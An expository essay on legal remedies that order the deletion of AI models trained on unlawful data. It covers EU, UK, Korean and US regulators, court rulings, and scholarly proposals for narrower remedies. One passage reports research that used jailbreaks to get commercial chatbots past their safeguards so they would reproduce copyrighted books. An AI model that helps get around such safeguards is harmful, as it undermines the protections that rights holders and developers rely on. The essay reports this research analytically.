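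The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal on October 19–21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues, largely from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. The court must consider whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International says that Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that it does the monitoring itself. Even if Clearview loses, it might not have to delete anything at once, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the substance of the fine and the enforcement notice.

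### Chatbots in Italy and Ireland

The chatbot cases concerned the models more directly, because regulators objected to how companies had trained them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. In April the Garante set conditions for restoring the service. OpenAI had to explain its processing, let people object to the use of their data for training, and correct false statements about them on request, or erase the data if it couldn't correct them. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month.

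The Garante announced its final decision in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, fined the company €15 million, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The model stayed in service. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

The Garante took similar action against Replika, an app that provides an AI companion. In February 2023 it ordered the app's US developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, mainly because of the risks to children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis, explaining its practices poorly and failing to check users' ages. The fine covered only the running of the service, and the Garante then opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the language model behind the app.

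In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. As with Clearview, the order depended on a foreign company's cooperation. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights for anyone to download, so even if it had fully obeyed an order to destroy the model, copies would have remained on other people's computers.

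Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X, formerly Twitter, for the whole EU. X had been using public posts to train Grok, a chatbot from its sister company xAI. In August 2024 the Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. X agreed not to use posts by European users that it had collected between May 7 and August 1. On September 4 it made this commitment permanent, which ended the court case. The announced terms did not mention any model that had already been trained on the posts. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on such posts was lawful.

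On the day the court case ended, the Commission asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models in general. Its questions included whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data, and what the consequences are for a model if its training was unlawful.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It gives national authorities a test to apply to each model.

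The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract that person's data from the model or that a query would return it, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. A model that reliably produces one private individual's phone number would therefore fail, even if nobody else's data could be obtained from it.

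An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the training data, how the developer releases the model, the cost and time an attack would take, and the technology available, including future developments. The authority must consider direct access to the model as well as access through a chatbot that filters its output. It should also allow for unintended disclosure, such as a leak of the weights. A model that passes while only its developer has the weights might therefore fail once the developer publishes them, or once someone finds a better attack.

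The developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous, such as documentation of how it limited the personal data in training or how the model withstood attacks. A model designed to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't qualify as anonymous.

If a model holds personal data, people can ask for the erasure of data that a company processed unlawfully, and an authority can order the erasure even if nobody asks. Deleting the whole model remains a last resort. A company that acquires someone else's model also has a duty to check, before using it, where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found the training unlawful.

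If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made it anonymous before putting it to use, the EDPB says that the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach doesn't make its use unlawful. By contrast, an FTC order like Everalbum's requires a company to delete a model because of how the company built it, whatever the weights now reveal. The EDPB adds that authorities may still impose corrective measures for the original training, and it refers back to the paragraphs that list erasing the model among those measures. An authority could read this as permission to order the deletion of an anonymous model, but it would have trouble showing that the order was proportionate if nobody's data remained at risk. National law can be stricter. The opinion cites a provision of the Italian data protection code that bans the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

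### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months earlier, in July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg had argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's weights then record mathematical relationships between tokens, drawn from a vast number of documents. The authority held that neither the tokens nor the weights contain information about an identifiable person. When a chatbot prints somebody's name and address, it generates them from these relationships instead of looking up a record.

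If Hamburg is right, storing a language model is not processing personal data, so nobody could use the GDPR to demand that a company erase or correct the model itself. People's rights would apply to the prompts and answers of the chatbot built on it. Unlawful training would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

In its opinion, the EDPB responds to the part of the argument about tokens by saying that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. For example, none of the numbers in a compressed photo file is a piece of a face, but software can turn them back into one. On this view, whether a model holds personal data depends on whether anyone can recover the information, and how easily.

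Hamburg's authority also considered attacks that extract training data. It thought that these would often take disproportionate effort. It also thought that a name in a model's output does not prove that the model had stored it, since the model might have produced a plausible combination by chance. Experiments can test this claim.

### How much training text comes back out

Researchers say a model has memorized a passage of its training text when it can reproduce that passage. Books are convenient for measuring memorization because researchers can compare the model's output with the original. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models whose weights anyone can download. They took 100-token passages from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would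 continue with exactly the next 50.

Having the weights made this possible without generating any text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole continuation is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each p is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. A product of one half requires an average of about 0.986 for each token, since 0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.5. Nobody reaches that by guessing, because the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

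Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, passed the one-half threshold for about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13 percent. An earlier Meta model of similar size, Llama 1 65B, passed it for only 4.4 percent of the Harry Potter book. Memorization therefore depends heavily on the text and the model. The results for the two books probably differ because famous books appear in training data many times, through copies, quotations and reviews.

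A second study, *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested commercial chatbots whose weights are not public. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more, then measured how much of the book they recovered in long, nearly verbatim blocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent, but only after the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak, and stopped after 4 percent.

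Developers have since replaced all four models, but the results count against any general claim that language models keep no training text. A chance combination of tokens is an implausible explanation for reproducing 95.8 percent of a novel. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because the model eventually refused to continue. The test therefore measured its safeguards as well as its memorization, and its weights may hold more of the text than the researchers could extract.

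These findings do not apply directly to personal data. A private person's address may appear once in the training data, while a famous book appears many times, so most individuals' details are probably much harder to recover. But some can be recovered, as Google's researchers showed when they extracted names and addresses from ChatGPT. Since the EDPB's test covers every person in the data, a low average rate of memorization is not enough to show that a model passes. An authority would have to look for the people whose data the model repeats, and failing to find any would be weak evidence that there are none.

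### Munich and London on copyright

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. Both were copyright cases, and neither court applied the GDPR. But the courts faced the same factual problem as a regulator deciding whether a model holds personal data, because both copies and personal data can exist in a form that nobody can read directly.

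GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had printed the lyrics largely as written in response to simple prompts. On November 11 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It reasoned that the model's weights must contain the lyrics, because the printed text was too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence. The court held that storing the lyrics in the weights was a reproduction under copyright law, even though they were spread over the weights as numbers. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover a lasting copy inside a model.

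The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models as well as in ChatGPT's answers, but did not order it to destroy a model. An output filter would keep the lyrics out of the answers but leave the copies in the weights, so full compliance seems to require retraining or some way of removing nine songs from a finished model. The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

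The High Court in London had reached the opposite result on November 4. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, like model weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that this model was not one, because its weights were the product of patterns learned in training and it did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

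The two judgments conflict less than the results suggest. The Munich court considered nine texts that the model could reproduce, and inferred from this that the model contained them. The London court considered a claim about an entire model, on evidence that it did not store the photographs. A judge could accept both findings of fact, since a model can memorize a few works and learn only general patterns from millions of others. The courts still disagree on a narrower legal point. The Munich court counted a work as copied if the model could reproduce it, while the London court held that making copies during training does not turn the resulting model into an infringing copy. The Munich court's approach is closer to the EDPB's because both depend on what people can extract from the model.

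### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets authorities act against an AI system without deciding what its weights contain. As Jotwell notes, they can order its "withdrawal" or "recall". Withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means returning systems that customers already have to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. The European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of these measures requires the provider to erase its own copy of the weights, so a company that withdraws a model could correct the fault and offer it again. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, a close description of Clearview's business, but the ban is also difficult to enforce against a company that has no presence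 in Europe.

### South Korea's order against Alipay

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has gone further than European regulators. In January 2025 it ordered Alipay, the Chinese payment company, to destroy a model built on the data of people who used Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. Kakao Pay had sent Alipay information on all of its users, about 40 million people, without their consent. Alipay used it to calculate a score for Apple that estimated how likely a customer was to have too little money in their account for a purchase. The data even covered Android users who had no reason to pay Apple.

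The Commission fined Kakao Pay nearly 6 billion won, about $4 million, and also fined Apple. It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model it had built. An order to the data supplier alone would not have bound Alipay. The case was also easier than one involving a chatbot would be, because the scoring model had a single purpose and drew on data from an identifiable source. The Commission could order its destruction without taking a general-purpose product away from millions of other people.

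## The case for destroying the whole model

In 2019 the FTC settled two large privacy cases and let both companies keep their algorithms. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion but did not have to give up any face recognition technology. Google and YouTube paid a penalty for collecting children's data without parental consent. Both settlements passed 3–2, with Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissenting. He objected that the YouTube penalty would not reverse the increased value of a "predictive algorithm trained by ill-gotten data" (quoted in Wilf-Townsend).

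The Everalbum settlement of January 2021 met that objection, and Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called it "an important course correction". Everalbum had allegedly used its free app to lure users into supplying photos that would improve the face recognition technology it marketed to clients in security and air travel. If it had deleted only the photos, the company would have kept the technology they were collected to improve.

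In a speech the next month, which Hutson and Winters quote, then-acting FTC chair Rebecca Kelly Slaughter compared the order to making deceptive sellers give up what customers paid them, which she said the agency does routinely. She argued that when a company collects data unlawfully, its benefit is the algorithm, so it should give up the algorithm.

Tiffany Li argues for the same remedy on behalf of the people whose data is used. Deleting their data doesn't remove its imprint on a trained model, which Li calls the "algorithmic shadow," so Li proposes adding a right to model deletion to privacy laws. Wilf-Townsend adds that a company that keeps its model can use it to help train the next one, which partly makes up for losing the data.

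In the statement on Everalbum, Chopra also called current face recognition "fundamentally flawed" and supported moratoriums on it, so Chopra had little reason to regret losing the technology. This argument for deletion applies only to some models. Someone who values a model's uses can agree that wrongdoers shouldn't profit from it and still consider its destruction a loss.

### What a company stands to lose

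Slaughter wrote that the remedy should show companies that collecting data illegally to train AI is "not worth it". Whether a company would profit from doing so depends on what it would pay to get the data lawfully, how likely regulators are to catch it, and what it would lose if caught.

In an example with invented numbers, a company can license a dataset for $10 million or take it without permission. It thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a regulator will find out and order deletion. Replacing the dataset would cost $4 million, and the model trained on it is worth $60 million to the company. Leaving fines aside, the expected loss from taking the data is the chance of an order multiplied by the value of what the order destroys.

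| What the order destroys | Expected loss | Licence fee | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 0.25 × $4 million = $1 million | $10 million | Take the data |
| Dataset and model | 0.25 × $64 million = $16 million | $10 million | Buy the licence |

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, call the first row a moral hazard. If the expected penalty is below the cost of licensing, taking the data becomes "a rational strategy". They cite Everalbum as a case in which a regulator avoided this by ordering the deletion of the model itself.

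The result depends heavily on the chance of an order. With these numbers, the two choices have the same expected cost when that chance is 10/64, or about 16 percent. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $6.4 million, and the company takes the data even though it might lose the model. The FTC has issued roughly a dozen model deletion orders since 2019, so a company might well guess its risk is low.

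A large enough fine would deter the company just as well. Wilf-Townsend accepts this but sees no reason to expect damages under existing law to come near the value of a model. A company that has paid a fine can also keep using the model, so any harm from its use continues.

Some evidence indicates that companies respond to this kind of calculation. According to Chopra, Everalbum took greater care with users in Illinois, Washington and Texas, which had passed laws on face recognition and biometric data. The alleged deception targeted people in states without such laws. This suggests that the company adjusted its conduct to its legal risk. But those state laws relied mainly on damages and penalties, so the example doesn't show that the threat of deletion changes what companies do.

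### A rule without a price

Privacy harms are hard to price. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a person's location, which may be worth very little to an advertiser but can do serious harm if it helps a stalker find them. When a company sells or loses customers' data, courts often refuse to put a dollar value on the injury, and people who were plainly wronged may recover nothing.

A model deletion order doesn't require that figure, because it targets something the company holds. It may also help private claimants get into US federal court, where they have to show a real injury before the judge will consider the case. Someone who can't prove a past loss may still be able to argue that the model's continued existence harms them.

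The alternative is to work out how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider this. Margot Kaminski warns in a Jotwell review that it could bring back the valuation problems that made deletion attractive.

Under the whole-model rule, a regulator needs to establish only whether the company used the data in training. Hutson and Winters think clear rules let agencies act faster and leave less room for political interference. They point to Kurbo, where COPPA set out specific duties that the company had allegedly broken. The rule is also simple for companies to plan for. One unlawful dataset puts the whole model at risk, so a company has a strong reason to record where its data came from and leave out anything doubtful. Hutson and Winters don't want a company to avoid deleting its model because its records are poor or it is "too big to disgorge".

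Hutson and Winters accept that the remedy is blunt, and regard this as necessary to change companies' incentives. In their 2022 draft, they acknowledge that an out-of-date privacy policy could be enough to taint a model, and that losing a central model could close a company. Critics call such a penalty grossly disproportionate. The rule is also less clear when a company buys a model and adjusts it with unlawful data, a case Hutson and Winters raise but leave open. A regulator could order the company to destroy its adjusted copy, but the seller's original never contained the data.

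### Whether a company can cure the wrong afterwards

Some developers hope to avoid liability by filtering a model's output or making it unlearn the disputed data. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that these developers would still be liable even if the methods worked perfectly, so that the altered model gave every answer with exactly the same probability as a model retrained without that data.

Their main argument is that copyright infringement is complete when someone makes an unauthorized copy, so a developer who downloads a pirated library has infringed before training begins. Deleting the files later may reduce the damages but can't undo the infringement. Developers may also have broken a licence or a website's terms of use, which can restrict how they use data even where copyright law would allow it.

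This is a good argument against treating unlearning as a defence, but it doesn't establish that a court should order the model destroyed. Destroying the model can't undo the copying either. Courts usually award money for completed wrongs, and the thief in the analogy has to return the goods but doesn't have to destroy the shop that the theft helped to build.

Two further claims in the paper do bear on the model. One is that the weights may be a copy, because they are a stable file from which someone might recover the work using a machine. The Munich court accepted similar reasoning for nine songs, while the London court rejected it for Stable Diffusion. The claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption of perfect unlearning, because it depends on the work still being recoverable. It is a stronger argument against relying on output filters, which leave the weights unchanged.

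The other claim is that the developer keeps a gain even after deleting the source files, because it has avoided the cost of obtaining good data lawfully and has reached the market sooner. This is Chopra's argument applied to copyright, and it is a better reason for extending the remedy to the model than the timing of the infringement.

All of this assumes that training on copyrighted work without permission is unlawful, which is disputed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), one of the cases the paper relies on, the judge held that using books to train a model was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not. On that view, a developer may be liable for how it got the books even if it trained the model lawfully.

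Utsunomiya and colleagues also propose a remedy short of destroying everything. They recommend that developers save checkpoints often. If a source turns out to be unauthorized, the developer should return to the last checkpoint before the model was trained on it and retrain from there on lawful data. The developer would lose the later weights but keep the work done before the unauthorized source was used.

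### The FTC's authority after AMG

Three months after the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement, the Supreme Court restricted the agency's power to recover money, which Slaughter had used as a comparison. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* concerned Scott Tucker, whom the agency accused of deceptive payday lending. A district court had used Section 13(b) to bar Tucker from future violations and to order him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The Supreme Court ruled that the section did not authorize the order to pay, as Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) explains.

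The decision was unanimous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Court relied on the section's mention of only injunctions and on the structure of the section and the whole Act. Romoser (2021), in *Unanimous court curtails FTC's ability to obtain restitution for deceptive practices*, quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's description of the relief the section allows as "prospective, not retrospective". The FTC can still recover money by another route, but it must first obtain a cease and desist order in its own administrative proceedings, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

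Breyer's wording supports Wilf-Townsend's view that model deletion remains available after AMG, since a deletion order controls what a company can do from then on. Hutson and Winters seem to have changed their minds. They wrote in their 2022 draft that AMG had ruled out model deletion under Section 13(b), but Wilf-Townsend cites their published 2024 version to support the opposite view.

The ruling also doesn't directly affect orders the FTC issues through its administrative process, as it did against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. Slaughter based the agency's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". The Supreme Court has long read that power broadly. In *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), it said the agency doesn't have to limit an order to the exact conduct the agency found unlawful, and may "close all roads to the prohibited goal".

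If the FTC ever has to defend a deletion order under Section 13(b), it could argue that the model still reveals people's data or draws unwelcome inferences about them, so destroying it would prevent future harm, which sounds like the purpose of an injunction. If it relies instead on Chopra's point about the fruits of deception, it is describing a past gain, and the company can reply that AMG doesn't allow the agency to recover past gains. The argument that commissioners have used most in public is therefore the riskiest one to use in court. Hutson and Winters want legislators to write the remedy into law partly to protect it from such a challenge. The FTC considered putting it into a regulation in 2022 but had not done so by the time Wilf-Townsend wrote.

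Copyright claimants have a clearer text to rely on. The Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can make infringing copies. The New York Times cites this provision in asking the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models. Wilf-Townsend cites a count from early 2024 in which four of 16 copyright complaints about generative AI explicitly asked for models to be destroyed. Even if the claimant wins, the court may refuse to order destruction.

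Most model deletion orders came after April 2021, which partly supports Kaminski's suspicion that deletion served to replace the lost monetary remedies. The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders came earlier, but the FTC's power to obtain restitution was already in doubt, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that Section 13(b) did not authorize it. Chopra pointed to another limit on the FTC's monetary remedies in January 2021, complaining that it couldn't seek penalties for a first offence in cases like Everalbum's because it had never turned its past decisions on data abuse into a formal rule.

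The agency still obtained money in some deletion cases. WW and Kurbo paid a penalty under COPPA, a remedy that AMG did not affect, and Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. The loss of Section 13(b) payments probably made deletion more attractive to the agency, but the change of leadership in 2021 and the growing commercial value of models could also explain the increase in orders.

### What a company keeps after deletion

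If the aim is to leave a wrongdoer with no profit, deleting the model only partly achieves that. Everalbum paid no penalty, which Chopra called "unfortunate". It kept whatever it had earned from face recognition, and it could keep its customers if it had a replacement ready by the deletion deadline. Its engineers still knew which designs and training methods had worked, and according to Wilf-Townsend, the company had trained on public datasets, which it could use again.

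These advantages can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose taking the data lets the company skip a year of licence negotiations, and launching a year sooner earns it an extra $12 million. Acting lawfully now costs the company $22 million, the $10 million fee plus the $12 million it forgoes. The expected loss from taking the data is still $16 million, so the company takes the data. Making the company repay the $12 million if it is caught would raise the expected loss only to $19 million, because it is caught only one time in four. To make the two choices equal, the order would have to include $24 million in penalties, on top of the loss of the data and the model.

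Another way to remove a head start is to make the company wait. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 1990 trade secrets case in which a US court approved an injunction to cancel a defendant's lead. A regulator could similarly bar a company from selling a replacement model for the amount of time the unlawful data saved it, though the Everalbum order did not do this.

Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion can also miss the wrongdoer, because different companies often collect the data, train the model and build products on it. A broker that unlawfully gathers data and sells it to a developer has no model to lose, so if a regulator only orders the developer to destroy its model, the broker keeps the money from the sale.

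## The case for narrower remedies

An order that covers any model built "in whole or in part" with unlawful data applies to a model trained only on such data and also to one trained on a single unlawful file among billions. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Under it, OpenAI could have to delete its language models for training them on one 500-word blog post that it had no right to use.

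Wilf-Townsend doesn't think the FTC has misused the rule so far. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialized models that depended heavily on the disputed data. But OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on 13 trillion tokens, of which the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 1.18 million, or 0.000009 percent. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the model, even though it would probably write code and translate just as well without them.

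### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend builds a test from equity, the part of the law that gives judges discretion over injunctions. The judge first roughly estimates what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. Otherwise, the judge considers whether the company's culpability or the balance of hardships justifies deletion anyway, and whether a less burdensome order would be enough.

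Two hypothetical models show how this works. Model A is a face recognition system trained on 10 million photos, 9 million of them from users its developer had deceived. Model B is a general image model trained on 1 billion photos. A supplier had assured Model B's developer that it held the rights to all of them, but it lacked the rights to 10 million, or 1 percent.

| | Model A (hypothetical) | Model B (hypothetical) |
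|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | $20 million | $200 million |
| Value without the unlawful photos | $3 million | $199 million |
| Share owed to the unlawful photos | 17/20 = 85 percent | 1/200 = 0.5 percent |
| Culpability | The developer deceived its users | The developer relied on its supplier |
| Hardship if the model survives | The developer keeps profiting from the deception | Slight, if the model doesn't reproduce the photos |
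| Hardship if the developer deletes it | Loss of a model it mostly owes to the deception | Loss of a mostly lawful model, and of a service its customers use |
| Less burdensome order | A payment close to the model's full value | A modest payment and an output filter |
| Likely result | Delete | Keep |

A judge could order Model A deleted based only on the estimate of value. Deleting Model B would destroy $200 million in value to remove a $1 million gain.

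Wilf-Townsend compares cases like Model B to disputes over buildings that extend slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually refuse to order demolition if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder didn't know about the boundary. The builder may have to buy the strip of land instead. Someone who takes another person's lumber by mistake and builds something from it can often keep the result and pay for the lumber. But these rules leave the lawbreaker at a disadvantage. Courts order the removal of many encroaching buildings, and they are much less forgiving if the builder knew about the boundary.

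Small changes to the facts could therefore lead a judge to order Model B deleted. If the developer had known about the photos and used them anyway, its culpability might justify a penalty out of proportion to its gain. Wilf-Townsend gives Amazon as an example of such conduct. According to the FTC, the company discovered several times over the years that it was failing to delete Alexa users' location data, and each time it didn't fix the problem. A judge might also order deletion if Model B could reproduce private photos and no filter reliably prevented it, even if the developer was innocent.

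The number of victims matters too. If each of the 10 million photos belongs to a different person and its use caused $5 of harm, each claimant's hardship is far smaller than the developer's, but together the claimants have lost $50 million. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), Wilf-Townsend argues that group lawsuits let claimants prove harm, and let courts assign remedies, for the group as a whole.

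Deletion is also more likely to be wasteful when a public agency, rather than a private plaintiff, brings the case. If users win an order to delete Model A, the developer can offer to pay them not to enforce it. The model will survive if the developer values it more than the users value its deletion. The FTC can't easily make such a bargain, because it would be taking money to let a company keep benefiting from a violation. Wilf-Townsend therefore advises public agencies to take extra care before ordering deletion, even when most of a model's value comes from unlawful data.

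The opportunity to bargain is dangerous in cases like Model B. If a claimant had a 10 percent chance of getting the model destroyed, the developer would have reason to pay up to $20 million to settle, 20 times what it gained from the photos. Wilf-Townsend worries that claimants would bring weak cases in hope of such settlements, and that developers would hesitate to build useful models.

Supporters of whole-model deletion can reply that a company still profits on average if it repays only its gain, and only when caught. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a low chance of detection can justify a penalty larger than the harm. If regulators catch one offender in four, a payment of $4 million would cancel out Model B's $1 million gain. Losing a $200 million model would be the right penalty only if they caught one in 200. A rate that low is plausible, since an outsider has little chance of finding 10 million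 unlawful photos in a private collection of a billion. But a fine of the same size would leave the developer's customers with a working model.

### Kaminski's objection about valuation

Margot Kaminski warns in Jotwell that the test could bring back valuation problems at its first step, in which a judge estimates how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data.

Even with perfect information, that share may have no single correct value. Suppose a company has two sets of photos, one public and one taken unlawfully from users. A model trained on either set alone would be worth $10 million, and a model trained on both is worth $12 million. Adding the users' photos to the public ones raises the model's value by $2 million, or 17 percent of the total. But if the company had started with the users' photos, they would have contributed $10 million, or 83 percent.

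Wilf-Townsend cites research on valuing data that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the company could have combined its datasets. Here the users' photos get

($10 million + $2 million) / 2 = $6 million,

or 50 percent. The company's expert would presumably argue for 17 percent and the claimant's for 83, and the choice could decide whether the model survives. Everalbum's position was similar, because it had combined its users' photos with public datasets. Wilf-Townsend infers that much of the commercial value came from the users' photos, since competitors could get the public ones too.

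Measuring the loss directly is also expensive. The most reliable way is to retrain the model without the photos and see what the new model is worth, and by then the company already has a lawful replacement. Smaller experiments could give an estimate, but the two sides would probably dispute it.

Wilf-Townsend answers that judges often won't need precision. John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* clearly contributed little to GPT-4, assuming that OpenAI trained on it, even though the exact contribution would be hard to determine. A specialized model trained almost entirely on unlawful data plainly gets most of its value from that data. This answer works for Models A and B. It works less well when, for example, a company trains a general model further on a small, unlawful set of medical records. The records might be a tiny fraction of all the training data and still be the only reason that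 hospitals buy the product. Wilf-Townsend admits that such cases will need care.

Kaminski's objection is therefore most serious for cases in the middle, and for regulators that lack the money to fight over expert evidence. Making the company prove which part of the value is lawful could reduce the burden. US copyright law has a similar rule for profits, under which the owner of a work has to show only the infringer's revenue, and the infringer has to prove its costs and how much of the profit came from sources other than the work. A company with poor records would then lose more of its profit, which also answers Hutson and Winters' concern that bad record-keeping could save a model from deletion.

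### Christina Lee on recalls and supply chains

Wilf-Townsend's test starts with unlawful data, but sometimes the wrong is how a company used a model. Christina Lee therefore separates data-based deletion, which can apply to a harmless model, from use-based deletion, which can apply even if the developer obtained all its data lawfully. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, as quoted in Jotwell, calls them "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics".

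Lee thinks use-based deletion should follow the law on product recalls. To get a recall, a regulator has to show "a pattern of hazardous defect" in normal or foreseeable use, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong, intentionally or otherwise. Recalls range from adding a warning label or making a small repair to stopping production and requiring refunds. Many manufacturers act voluntarily or after informal pressure.

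The Rite Aid case shows what a graded response might have involved. The FTC's complaint described poor images, untested face recognition software and badly trained staff, all of which a company can fix. A regulator treating the system like a recalled product could have required those fixes and banned the system only if false matches continued. The FTC instead imposed a five-year ban and required deletion. If the aim was to keep a dangerous product out of use, the ban already did that, and deletion mainly protected against a breach of the ban.

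Lee also argues that when several companies contribute to an AI product, deletion can hurt innocent users and miss the wrongdoer. Suppose a software company adapts a general model to screen job applicants, and the product unfairly rejects older people. If a regulator orders the general model destroyed, a hospital that uses it to translate patient letters can no longer do so, while the software company that caused the problem can switch to another general model and carry on.

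An order against the software company's adapted version would be better targeted, but when the fault is in the general model itself, a regulator can't avoid affecting innocent customers. Lee accepts that deletion may still be justified if the offence is "egregious" or the potential harm is great, but thinks many cases won't meet this standard.

If regulators always spared models with many innocent users, developers would have a reason to sign up customers quickly, before anyone discovered the unlawful data. A long deadline for deletion would reduce this problem by giving customers time to move to another supplier. The FTC's orders allowed up to 90 days, which may be too short for a hospital that has built its systems around one model.

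When a developer has published its model's weights, as DeepSeek did, an order to delete them leaves other people's copies in place. Wilf-Townsend sees arguments on both sides. Deletion would do little for the victims, but a company shouldn't be better off for having spread the harm by publishing its model.

### Copyright and general-purpose models

These arguments are most likely to reach a judge in copyright cases, because the Copyright Act expressly lets courts order destruction. Section 503 covers both infringing copies and the articles that can produce them, so a claimant could argue either that a model's weights are a copy of the work or that the model is an article for making copies.

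The statute's examples of such articles include plates, molds and film negatives, which usually have no purpose except to reproduce a particular work. A language model that can reproduce a newspaper article has many other uses. The section also allows "other reasonable disposition", so a judge can order something less than destruction. Wilf-Townsend adds that courts apply the usual four-part test for a permanent injunction. They consider whether the claimant has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, how the hardships compare, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest.

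The New York Times made the most prominent request for destruction, covering both models and training sets, in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In an early draft, *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argued that destruction would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in this case. The published article is more cautious, allowing that deletion might be justified if OpenAI turned out to have infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. This follows from the test, since the unlawful share would then be large, but the Times would have to rely on infringement of other people's work as well as its own.

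*Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) is more receptive to the Times's request. The harm is hard to measure, and Roberts considers the case ideal for testing bold remedies such as disgorgement of profits and forfeiture of algorithms. Roberts also asks how a court could separate tainted algorithms from lawful learning, and suggests that media companies may seek such remedies only to force negotiations. OpenAI argues that its training was fair use, and if the court agrees, there will be no infringing training to remedy.

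The largest settlement so far did not require the destruction of any model. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy only the downloaded files and copies of them, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the plaintiffs had little legal basis for demanding that Anthropic destroy a model. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, nonetheless treats *Bartz* as a leading example of how American courts approach destruction.

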